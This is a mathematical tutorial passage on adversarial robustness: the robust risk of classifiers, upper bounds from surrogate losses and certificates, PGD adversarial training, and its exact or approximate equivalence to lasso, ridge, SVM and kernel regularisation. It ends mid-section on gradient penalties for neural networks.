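# Upper bounds on the robust risk and adversarial training as regularised risk minimisation

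## What is the robust risk, and what is an upper bound on it good for?

The robust risk of a classifier is the probability that some small, allowed change to an input makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The concept comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs, most often images, that look unaltered to a person but that a neural network misclassifies. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) cites a fall in accuracy from about 96% on clean data to almost zero on adversarial examples. Robust risk matters wherever somebody gains from a wrong answer, as with malware filters, face recognition or the automatic reading of marked ballots.

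Nobody can minimise the robust risk of a large network directly, so researchers minimise some other quantity that they can compute. If that quantity is provably an upper bound on the robust risk of every classifier, then training that brings it down to 0.2 produces a classifier whose robust risk is at most 0.2. A lower bound gives no such guarantee, because training can bring it to zero while the classifier stays as easy to fool as before. However, an upper bound may be too loose to be informative, as with the number 1, which is an upper bound on every risk.

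### Three risks

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a list of pixel values, and returns one of several classes. A score function $f_\theta$ computes one number per class from the input and the network's weights $\theta$, and the prediction $F_\theta(x)$ is the class with the highest score. With only two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$, the sign of a single score gives the prediction. The product $y f_\theta(x)$ of the true label $y$ and the score is called the margin. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

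The perturbation set contains the inputs that an attacker may substitute for $x$:

$$B(x,\varepsilon)=\{x' : \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon\}.$$

Most work measures distance in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image with colour values from 0 to 255, a radius of $\varepsilon = 8/255$ lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 levels. The definition assumes that the true label is the same everywhere in the perturbation set. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) took the radii for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, from earlier researchers, who chose them with this condition in mind. They concede that robustness to such small changes is necessary but not sufficient, since a real attacker may rotate or recolour the image.

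For a random input $X$ with label $Y$, the three risks are

$$R_{\text{nat}}=\Pr[F_\theta(X)\ne Y],$$
$$R_{\text{rob}}=\Pr[\exists X'\in B(X,\varepsilon): F_\theta(X')\ne Y],$$
$$R_{\text{bdy}}=\Pr[F_\theta(X)=Y \text{ and } \exists X'\in B(X,\varepsilon): F_\theta(X')\ne Y].$$

Natural risk is the ordinary error rate. Boundary risk is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie too close to its decision boundary. Robust accuracy is $1-R_{\text{rob}}$.

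Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built their analysis on the identity

$$R_{\text{rob}}=R_{\text{nat}}+R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The proof has two cases. If the classifier is wrong on $x$, the pair is a natural error, and it is also a robust error because the perturbation set contains $x$. It is not a boundary error, which requires a correct answer on $x$. If the classifier is right on $x$, the pair is not a natural error, and it is a robust error exactly when some $x'$ in the perturbation set gets a wrong answer, which is the definition of a boundary error. In both cases the robust error equals the natural error plus the boundary error, with each counted as 0 or 1. Averaging over the data gives the identity, for any number of classes and any norm.

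In a small example, six points lie on a line, each with probability 1/6. The score is $f(x)=x$, so the classifier predicts "+" to the right of a threshold at 0, and the attacker may move a point by up to $\varepsilon=1$.

| Input | True label | Prediction | Distance to threshold | Counts towards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | − | − | 3 | no risk |
| −2 | + | − | 2 | natural risk |
| −0.5 | − | − | 0.5 | boundary risk |
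| 0.6 | + | + | 0.6 | boundary risk |
| 1.5 | + | + | 1.5 | no risk |
| 2.5 | + | + | 2.5 | no risk |

The natural risk is 1/6, the boundary risk 2/6 and the robust risk 3/6. Moving the threshold to −1.2 changes the score to $x+1.2$. The point at −0.5 is now misclassified, as the point at −2 already was, and every other point lies at least 1.8 from the threshold. The boundary risk drops to 0, so the robust risk falls to 2/6 even though the natural risk rises to 2/6.

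### From counting errors to minimising a loss

Trying every option is easy with six points and one threshold, but infeasible with millions of weights. The error count is flat almost everywhere as a function of the weights, so its gradient is zero there and can't show how to improve them. Zhang and colleagues note that minimising the error count is NP-hard in general, even at $\varepsilon=0$, where there is no attacker.

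The standard remedy is to replace the error count with a surrogate loss $\ell$, which is a smooth or convex function. One example is the hinge loss, $\max\{1-y f(x),0\}$. It is at least 1 when the margin $y f(x)$ is negative and never below 0, so it is never smaller than the error count. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for neural networks, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true class. With logarithms to base 2, it is also never smaller than the error count, because the network assigns a probability of at most 1/2 to the true class of a misclassified input, and $-\log_2(1/2)=1$.

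Empirical risk minimisation then means choosing the weights with the smallest average loss on $n$ training examples. Regularised empirical risk minimisation adds a penalty $\Omega$ with a weight $\lambda$:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\Omega(\theta).$$

A penalty for robustness discourages predictions that change when the input moves within the perturbation set, whereas ordinary penalties discourage large weights. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from the identity above, uses a robustness penalty of this kind.

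A more direct approach keeps the average but changes the point at which the loss is taken. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the min-max objective

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta),\qquad \rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation $\delta$ that gives the largest loss. In the outer minimisation, the defender chooses $\theta$ to minimise $\rho(\theta)$. If the loss $\ell$ is at least as large as the error count at every point, then its maximum over the perturbation set is at least as large as the worst-case error count there, so $R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le\rho(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. This is the simplest upper bound on the robust risk.

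On the six points, the worst perturbation pushes each point by 1 towards the wrong answer, which lowers every margin by 1. With the hinge loss, $\rho$ is about 1.23 for the threshold at 0 and 0.98 for the threshold at −1.2, while the true robust risks are 0.50 and 0.33. Both bounds are valid, but 0.98 guarantees almost nothing and 1.23 guarantees nothing, since a risk cannot exceed 1. They are still useful for training here because the more robust classifier has the lower bound. This ordering is not guaranteed. A similar mismatch occurs on clean inputs, where moving the threshold from 0 to −1.2 lowers the average hinge loss from 0.65 to 0.58 but raises the number of errors from one to two.

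### Projected gradient descent

In a neural network the inner maximum has no formula. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts at a random point of the perturbation set and repeats

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\nabla_x \ell(\theta,x^t,y)\big).$$

The gradient shows how the loss responds to each coordinate of the input. PGD moves every coordinate by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and the projection $\Pi$ maps the result back into the perturbation set if it falls outside. PGD adversarial training runs this attack on each batch of training examples, then updates the weights with the ordinary gradient of the loss at the attacked inputs.

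On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues trained a network against an attack that took seven steps of size 2 within a radius of 8 levels. The network classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 50.0% under the same seven-step attack and to 45.8% under a twenty-step version. The network and images were the same each time, so the apparent robust risk rose from 50.0% to 54.2% only because the attack searched for longer.

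### Attacks bound the risk from below, certificates from above

For a model with fixed weights, an attack proves a robust error on a test image when it finds a misclassified point in that image's perturbation set. If the attack fails, the image remains undecided, because a better attack might succeed. The share of proven errors in a sample of test images is therefore a lower bound on the robust risk on that sample. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that this holds for any attack and makes robustness testing different from ordinary testing. The error rate on held-out clean images is an unbiased estimate of the natural risk, but the error rate found by an attack can only underestimate the robust risk on the sample.

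A certificate works from the other side. It replaces the attacker's problem with an easier one that a computer can solve completely and whose answer is at least as bad for the classifier. If the classifier survives even that, no allowed perturbation can fool it on that image. Images without such a proof count as errors, and their share is an upper bound on the robust risk on the sample. (Leaderboards report accuracy, so there the directions swap: an attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy and a certificate a lower one.)

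Researchers use bounds because exact verification can be too slow. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced an algorithm for exact verification and proved that checking even simple properties of a network is NP-complete. According to *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), that algorithm can take several hours to verify one example on a network with 300 neurons.

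Good upper and lower bounds together confine the robust risk to a narrow range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a network trained for provable guarantees on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network kept 93.96% accuracy under attack and was certified to keep at least 93.32%, so its robust risk on the test set lies between 6.04% and 6.68%. A range this narrow is unusual. Croce and colleagues left certificates out of RobustBench because they often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks not trained for certification.

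For most networks, the evidence is a lower bound on the risk, and its usefulness depends on the attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make that bound more reliable. It runs four attacks with fixed settings: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and maximise different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as an error if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 published deterministic models, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

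Many of the largest drops came from gradient masking, in which a model looks robust because gradient attacks fail on it although adversarial inputs exist. Cross-entropy provides a clear mechanism. Its gradient with respect to the input is

$$(p_y-1)\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\nabla_x z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the score of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. If the network is so confident that $p_y$ rounds to 1 in the computer's arithmetic, every term vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy that kept 79.67% under their cross-entropy version of PGD and 40.22% under AutoAttack. Simply dividing its scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD far more effective.

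Gradient masking was widespread by 2018. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on masked gradients, and broke six of those completely and one in part. They list symptoms of masking, including one-step attacks that beat iterative ones and attack success rates that do not rise with the radius. PGD adversarial training passed their tests, and AutoAttack later lowered the measured robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues only from 47.04% to 44.04%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) still reports masking in ballot classifiers that were not designed to hide their gradients, caused by rounding in ordinary floating-point arithmetic.

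RobustBench deals with the problem partly by excluding models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop at prediction time, since no standard attack is reliable on them. AutoAttack remains the usual test for the other models, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says researchers widely regard it as the most reliable benchmark. However, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robustness measurements are sensitive to attack settings and implementation.

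By this measure, the boundary risk makes up most of the robust risk. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench lists for $\varepsilon=8/255$. On average, they classify 87.49% of clean images correctly and 53.44% under AutoAttack, so their natural risk is about 12.5% and their boundary risk is at least 34%. The most robust model reaches 93.6% and 75.28%, so its natural risk is 6.4% and its boundary risk is at least 18.3%.

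### Four gaps between the training loss and the robust risk

A PGD training run reports the average surrogate loss on the training sample, evaluated at the inputs that PGD found and with the current weights. This differs in four ways from the quantity of interest, which is the robust risk on new data.

1. Error count against surrogate loss. A suitably scaled loss is never below the error count, so this gap pushes the reported number above the risk. The price is looseness, and the six points show that the weights with the lower loss need not be the weights with fewer errors.

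2. Exact worst case against the attack's best find. PGD may miss the maximum, and this pushes the reported number down. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found final losses tightly clustered, which suggests that the shortfall is small for networks like theirs. They could not rule out isolated higher maxima. Because the surrogate pushes one way and the missed maxima the other, the PGD training loss is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the robust risk. Certified training replaces PGD's find with a computed upper bound and so removes the uncertainty about direction.

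3. Population against sample. The risks above are probabilities over all inputs that might occur, whereas training sees $n$ of them and fits the weights to those $n$. Zhang and colleagues state their bounds for the population and leave finite samples to later work.

4. Minimiser of the objective against the model that training reaches. The min-max problem is non-convex in the weights, so gradient steps may stop well short of the best solution. Even the direction of the steps needs an argument. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies using the gradient at the worst-case input, but it requires a continuously differentiable loss and an exact inner maximum. Networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, violate the first condition, and PGD violates the second. Mądry and colleagues observed that the adversarial loss fell steadily during training all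 the same, which is evidence that the steps lead downhill and leaves open how far down they get. An inequality such as $R_{\text{rob}}(\theta)\le\rho(\theta)$ holds wherever training stops. A theorem about the minimiser may not apply to the trained network at all.

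## When is adversarial training exactly equivalent to adding a penalty?

For a linear model, the inner maximum of the min-max objective has a closed-form formula, so adversarial training can be done without running an attack. The formula contains a norm of the weights, as do ordinary regularisation penalties. Whether adversarial training is equivalent to ordinary regularisation depends on whether the norm is inside or outside the loss, and on whether the attacker has a separate budget for each training example.

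Studying linear models may also help us understand neural networks. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, cite Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that neural networks may be fragile because of their linear nature.

### The worst case for a linear classifier

Take two classes and the score $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, with weights $w$ and an offset $b$. If the attacker moves the input by $\delta$, the margin becomes

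$$y\big(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w\cdot x+b)+y\,w\cdot\delta .$$

Only the last term depends on $\delta$, and the attacker wants it as negative as possible. The dual norm measures how far it can go:

$$\|w\|_*=\max_{\|u\|\le 1} w\cdot u .$$

A norm ball that contains $u$ also contains $-u$, so for either label the smallest value of $y\,w\cdot\delta$ over $\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$ is $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. A non-increasing loss $\varphi$ is largest where the margin is smallest. Therefore

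$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\varphi\big(y(w\cdot(x+\delta)+b)\big)=\varphi\big(y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big).$$

Khim and Loh prove the two steps separately. The step from the smallest margin to the largest loss holds for any score function, and linearity is needed only for the step that uses the dual norm.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the worst perturbation moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that lowers the margin. Moving coordinate $j$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_j|$, so the total reduction is $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is dual to $\ell_\infty$. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual, so the worst $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$.

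Let $w=(2,-1)$, $b=0$, $x=(1,\,0.5)$ and $y=+1$. The clean margin is $2-0.5=1.5$, and $\|w\|_1=3$. The worst margin is $1.5-0.3=1.2$ at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $1.5-0.9=0.6$ at $\varepsilon=0.3$. At $\varepsilon=0.3$ the attacked input is $(0.7,\,0.8)$, whose score is $1.4-0.8=0.6$. A single signed gradient step of size $\varepsilon$ on the cross-entropy loss reaches this point, so further PGD steps would not lower the margin.

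The error count is a non-increasing function of the margin. A linear classifier therefore makes a robust error exactly when reducing its clean margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ would cause an error, and the attack and the certificate give the same error count.

### A norm inside the loss and a norm outside it

A conventional penalty would add $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ to the loss instead of subtracting it from the margin. With the hinge loss, the example gives:

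| Radius ε | Worst margin | Hinge loss, norm inside | Hinge loss, norm outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The norm inside the loss adds nothing until the attacker has removed the 0.5 by which the clean margin exceeds 1. After that, both columns rise at the same rate and the difference stays at 0.5. Weight decay adds a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ to the loss, so, like the last column, it penalises large weights even when every example has a large margin.

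Doubling the weights changes none of the predictions, but at $\varepsilon=0.3$ it raises the worst margin from 0.6 to 1.2, so the hinge loss with the norm inside falls from 0.4 to 0, whereas the outside penalty doubles from 0.9 to 1.8. Adversarial training therefore penalises weights whose dual norm is large relative to the margin, rather than large weights as such. That ratio determines how far the point lies from the decision boundary.

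For the average hinge loss over a training sample, Khim and Loh derive an inequality that connects the two forms:

$$\text{worst-case loss}\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\times\text{(share of examples with positive worst-case loss)}.$$

They say that the extra term vanishes if the classifier gets the perturbed points right, but the worst margin must also be at least 1. In the example at $\varepsilon=0.3$, every allowed perturbation leaves the prediction correct, yet the worst-case loss is still 0.4. Replacing the share by 1 gives the full outside penalty, which is a valid upper bound but a loose one when a good robust classifier exists.

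### Support vector machines and the shared budget

A support vector machine (SVM) minimises the hinge loss plus a norm of the weights, with the norm outside. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this too is exactly a worst-case problem, although the attacker is a different one. For a linear classifier with hinge loss, their theorem has three conditions:

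- No linear classifier gets every training example right.
- The perturbations allowed for a single example form a bounded set that reaches equally far in opposite directions. Every norm ball centred at zero qualifies.
- The attacker has one budget $c$ for the whole training set. The budget may go to a single example or be spread over many, as in the constraint $\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c$.

Then the worst-case total loss satisfies

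$$\max_{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|\le c}\;\sum_{i=1}^n \max\{1-y_i(w\cdot(x_i-\delta_i)+b),0\}=c\|w\|_*+\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{1-y_i(w\cdot x_i+b),0\}.$$

The argument works for any fixed weights. The attacker can lower the margins by at most $c\|w\|_*$ in total, and the hinge loss never rises by more than the margin falls, so the left side cannot exceed the right. The attacker reaches equality by using the whole budget on one misclassified example, which the first condition guarantees exists. Its hinge loss is already positive, so any reduction in its margin raises the loss by the same amount, and the total increase is $c\|w\|_*$.

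Suppose the data consist of the earlier point, with margin 1.5, and a misclassified point with margin −0.5. Their clean losses are 0 and 1.5. With a shared $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, the attacker uses the whole budget on the second point and raises the total loss by 0.9, which is $0.3\times 3$, as the theorem requires. If each point has its own budget of 0.3, the losses rise by 0.4 and 0.9. The total increase is 1.3, less than the 1.8 that a penalty outside the loss would add for the two points. If the correctly classified point were the only one, the attacker could raise the loss by only 0.4 even with the shared budget, so the equality would fail without the first condition.

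PGD adversarial training gives every example its own budget. Xu and colleagues call this a box-type uncertainty set and consider it overly conservative, since it allows the worst disturbance to affect many examples at once. The outside penalty corresponds instead to an attacker with a limited total or average budget, so their result does not show that weight penalties and adversarial training are equivalent. Khim and Loh similarly observe that under Wasserstein robustness, where the attacker may shift the whole data distribution by a limited average distance, the bound for linear classifiers is essentially the one with the full outside penalty.

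Xu and colleagues wanted to explain why regularised SVMs do well on new data. They treat the test sample as a disturbed copy of the training sample, and the penalty then bounds the difference between the classification errors on the two samples.

### Squared loss, lasso and ridge

In regression the model predicts a number, and the residual is $y-w\cdot x$. A perturbation can shift the residual by any amount between $-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ and $+\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The attacker pushes it further from zero on whichever side it already lies, which gives

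$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(y-w\cdot(x+\delta)\big)^2=\big(|y-w\cdot x|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, used this formula to compare adversarial training with two standard methods. Lasso adds $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the mean squared residual and tends to set some weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression adds $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ and shrinks all weights smoothly. Multiplying out the square and averaging over the sample, with $r_i$ for the residuals, shows where the resemblance comes from:

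$$\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2+2\varepsilon\|w\|_*\cdot\frac1n\sum_i|r_i|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2 .$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the dual norm is $\|w\|_1$, and the middle term is a lasso penalty whose weight is $2\varepsilon$ times the mean absolute residual. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the last term is a ridge penalty with weight $\varepsilon^2$, while the middle term contains the unsquared norm. In both cases, the weight on the middle term shrinks as the fit improves, whereas $\lambda$ stays fixed.

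On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues traced how the fitted weights change as the radius or $\lambda$ varies. The curves for $\ell_\infty$ adversarial training and lasso were almost indistinguishable, and those for $\ell_2$ adversarial training and ridge were very similar over part of the range. Exact agreement requires fewer parameters than examples, input variables distributed symmetrically around zero, and a suitable radius.

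Adversarial training differs from lasso and ridge at both small and large values of the radius or penalty, as a single example with $x=1$ and $y=1$ shows. For $w$ between 0 and 1, the adversarial loss is $(1-(1-\varepsilon)w)^2$, so the best weight is 1 for every radius $\varepsilon$ below 1 and jumps to 0 once the radius passes 1. Lasso gives $w=1-\lambda/2$ (for $\lambda$ up to 2) and ridge gives $w=1/(1+\lambda)$, so both shrink the weight as soon as $\lambda$ is positive.

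Ribeiro and colleagues proved general versions of both effects. With more parameters than examples and linearly independent training inputs, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly. Below a threshold radius, which depends on the data, adversarial training selects the one among them with the smallest dual norm, and the same vector remains optimal all the way down to $\varepsilon=0$ without reaching it. At the other end, the zero vector is optimal if and only if

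$$\varepsilon\ge\frac{\big\|\sum_i y_i x_i\big\|}{\sum_i|y_i|},$$

with the numerator measured in the attack's norm. Ridge regression reaches zero only in the limit of an infinite penalty.

By the first of these results, the root mean squared error of any linear model rises by at most $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ under attack, so a perfect fit with a small dual norm is also fairly robust. The small norm must be the dual of the norm that limits the attack. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the corresponding bound of Ribeiro and colleagues for the perfect fit with the smallest $\ell_2$ norm grows with the square root of the number of features.

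### How the penalty changes during training

Because the middle term contains the residuals, the strength of the penalty depends on how far training has progressed. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, calculated how training progresses for $\ell_2$-adversarial least squares in an idealised setting. The inputs are Gaussian and very high-dimensional, and stochastic gradient descent uses a fresh example at every step and solves the inner maximisation exactly.

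Let $q$ be the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights divided by the root mean squared error on clean inputs. The average direction of each step is then the same as in ridge regression with the penalty weight

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\varepsilon^2+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\,/q}{1+\varepsilon\sqrt{2/\pi}\;q},$$

and with a learning rate multiplied by the denominator. The factor $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.80$ is the ratio of the mean absolute value to the root mean square of a Gaussian variable with mean zero. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the effective penalty is about 0.80 when $q=0.1$, 0.083 when $q=1$ and 0.010 when $q=10$. A model with small weights and large errors thus experiences strong shrinkage, and the shrinkage fades if the errors fall while the weights grow.

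If $q$ converges to a limit, the weights converge in high dimension to the solution of an ordinary ridge regression with the corresponding $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$. If $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ were known in advance, ridge regression could give the same weights without adversarial training. But $\lambda_{\text{eff}}$ depends on the data and on the outcome of training, so the formula can't be used to compute it beforehand.

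The random part of the steps does not match ridge regression exactly, and Sabelli shows only that the two paths stay close. Without label noise, a small enough constant learning rate takes ordinary least squares steadily closer to its solution, but Sabelli proves that no constant rate guarantees this for the adversarial version. The worst-case errors remain positive at the optimum, so each new example still disturbs the weights there.

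### Which norm suits which attack?

Practitioners often combine adversarial training with a separate weight penalty. This can help even in a linear classifier, where the loss already contains the dual norm of the weights, because that norm has little effect on the loss for examples with large worst-case margins. When data are scarce, many different weight vectors achieve such margins on the whole training set, and an explicit penalty helps to select among them.

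Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, asked which norm this additional penalty should use. They derived exact formulas for the natural and robust risk of a linear classifier as the number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio. They assumed Gaussian inputs and labels from a linear rule, possibly with noise, and tuned the penalty weight separately for each norm. They also ran simulations in 1,000 dimensions.

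Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the $\ell_1$ penalty beats the $\ell_2$ penalty when the radius is large and $n/d$ is small. The advantage comes from the boundary risk, the extra risk that the attack adds. As $n/d$ approaches zero, this risk vanishes with the $\ell_1$ penalty but not with the $\ell_2$ or $\ell_3$ penalty. The natural risk is still near one half with any of these penalties, because the classifier has almost no data per dimension.

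Without an attacker, $\ell_2$ works better than $\ell_1$ for these Gaussian data. Vilucchio and colleagues varied the exponent $r$ in the penalty $\sum_j|w_j|^r$ at $n/d=1$ and found that the best exponent moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack radius grew. The dual norm is therefore the right choice for strong attacks, but not in general.

A similar pattern holds when the attacker can move further in some directions than in others. If the attack's norm is $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta}$ for a positive definite matrix $\Sigma$, the dual norm replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma^{-1}$, so it penalises weights most heavily in the directions where the attacker can move furthest. Penalising this dual norm gave the lowest robust risk in their comparison. Their finite-sample bound is consistent with this result, since the term that grows with $\varepsilon$ contains the dual norm of the weights.

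### Kernel methods

A kernel method fits nonlinear functions by mapping each input $x$ to a long, possibly infinite, list of features $\psi(x)$ and predicting with a function that is linear in those features, $f(x)=\langle f,\psi(x)\rangle$. The norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ replaces the weight norm, and smoother functions generally have smaller norms. With the kernel $k(x,x')=\langle\psi(x),\psi(x')\rangle$, we can compute inner products without listing the features.

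Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker perturb the features instead of the input. The derivation for squared loss then carries over unchanged:

$$\max_{\|d\|_{\mathcal H}\le\varepsilon}\big(y-\langle f,\psi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2=\big(|y-f(x)|+\varepsilon\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\big)^2 .$$

For attacks on the input itself, this is an upper bound. The feature attacker can reproduce the effect of any input change that moves the features by at most $\varepsilon$, and can also choose feature vectors that correspond to no input. With the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2)$, the squared distance between the features of $x$ and $x'$ is $2-2\exp(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2)$. At $\gamma=1$, a feature radius of 0.1 therefore covers input changes up to an $\ell_2$ distance of about 0.07.

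Xu and colleagues had earlier included a theorem relating robustness in feature space directly to robustness in input space, but Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) published what they describe as a counterexample in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*. Their objection applies to this kernel theorem, not to the linear equivalence. The 2025 result is only an inequality in one direction, which holds because one set of perturbations contains the other.

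The new formulation also makes it easier to choose the radius when the aim is accuracy on clean data. Suppose $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\sigma w_i$, where $f^*$ is the true function, $R=\|f^*\|_{\mathcal H}$ its norm, $\sigma$ the noise level and $w_i$ noise of unit size. Let $g$ be the strongest correlation that a function of norm 1 can have with the unit noise. For common kernels such as the Gaussian, $g$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, whatever the value of $\sigma$. Ribeiro and colleagues bound the mean squared distance between the fitted and the true function at the training inputs by

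$$4\Big(\frac{2\sigma R}{\varepsilon}+R^2\Big)(\varepsilon+g)^2\quad\text{(adversarial)},\qquad \frac{2(R\lambda+\sigma g)^2}{\lambda}\quad\text{(kernel ridge)}.$$

Setting $\varepsilon=g$ turns the first bound into $32\,\sigma Rg+16R^2g^2$ and requires no knowledge of $\sigma$ or $R$. The ridge bound reaches the same order, $8\,\sigma Rg$, only at $\lambda=\sigma g/R$, which requires knowing the ratio of noise to signal. With the uninformed choice $\lambda=g$, the ridge bound becomes $2(R+\sigma)^2g$, which stays at least of order $R^2g$ even when there is hardly any noise. The expanded squared loss suggests why adversarial training does not need this ratio, since its middle term contains the mean absolute residual, which grows with the noise and adjusts the penalty accordingly. The constant in the adversarial bound is four times that of well-tuned ridge, so the advantage is in the scaling.

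This recipe shrinks the radius as data accumulate, but the perturbations an attacker can make do not shrink with $n$. For robustness, Ribeiro and colleagues recommend a fixed radius proportional to the size of the expected attack. Their results on Abalone, a standard regression dataset, show the difference. They report $R^2$, the share of variance explained, which is negative for a model that predicts worse than a constant.

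| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack, radius 0.1 | ℓ∞ attack, radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge, λ from cross-validation | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Feature attack, radius shrinking as 1/√n | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Feature attack, fixed radius 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Input attack in ℓ∞ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |

Training directly against input attacks barely improved on kernel ridge, even under the attack norm used in training. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that training against feature attacks is easier to optimise. If so, minimising an upper bound well worked better than minimising the intended objective badly, but a poorly tuned baseline would also explain the results.

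### What the equality needs from the model

The dual-norm formula works because a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$ for every input $x$. If the change depended on $x$, the penalty would vary between examples, and no function of the weights alone could replace the maximisation over $\delta$.

The perturbation set must also have the same symmetric shape around every example. Real images violate this slightly, because a black pixel cannot become darker. If the attacker must keep pixel values in the valid range, $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$ may overstate the damage, so the formula becomes an upper bound.

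The equivalence also depends on having only two classes, because the attacker then has a single margin to reduce. With a one-dimensional input $x$, three classes could have scores $0$, $x$ and $-x$, where the first class is the true one. Increasing $x$ raises the score of one wrong class and lowers the score of the other. Cross-entropy depends on both scores, so no single perturbation is the worst for each term of the loss. Choosing a separate worst perturbation for each wrong class restores the dual norm but again gives only an upper bound.

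A neural network lacks the first property because its slope varies between inputs and within a single perturbation set. Khim and Loh recover a formula by letting the attacker choose a different perturbation for every path through the network. The result is an upper bound that contains the dual norm of the first-layer weights, but a real attacker may not be able to attain it. The alternative is to keep a single perturbation and replace $w$ with the network's gradient at $x$, which leads to gradient penalties but makes the formula an approximation.

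## What penalty does adversarial training amount to in a neural network?

Within a small enough perturbation set, the loss of a neural network is close to a linear function whose slope is its gradient with respect to the input. Replacing the loss with this function turns adversarial training into ordinary training with a penalty on the gradient. The approximation error grows roughly with the square of the set's radius, and at the radii used in practice it can be far larger than the penalty.

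### The worst case to first order

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, with the label and the weights held fixed, and $g=\nabla_x\ell(x)$ for its gradient. Taylor's theorem gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between $x$ and $x+\delta$. If we drop the last term, the attacker only has to maximise $g\cdot\delta$, and the definition of the dual norm gives

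$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|g\|_* .$$

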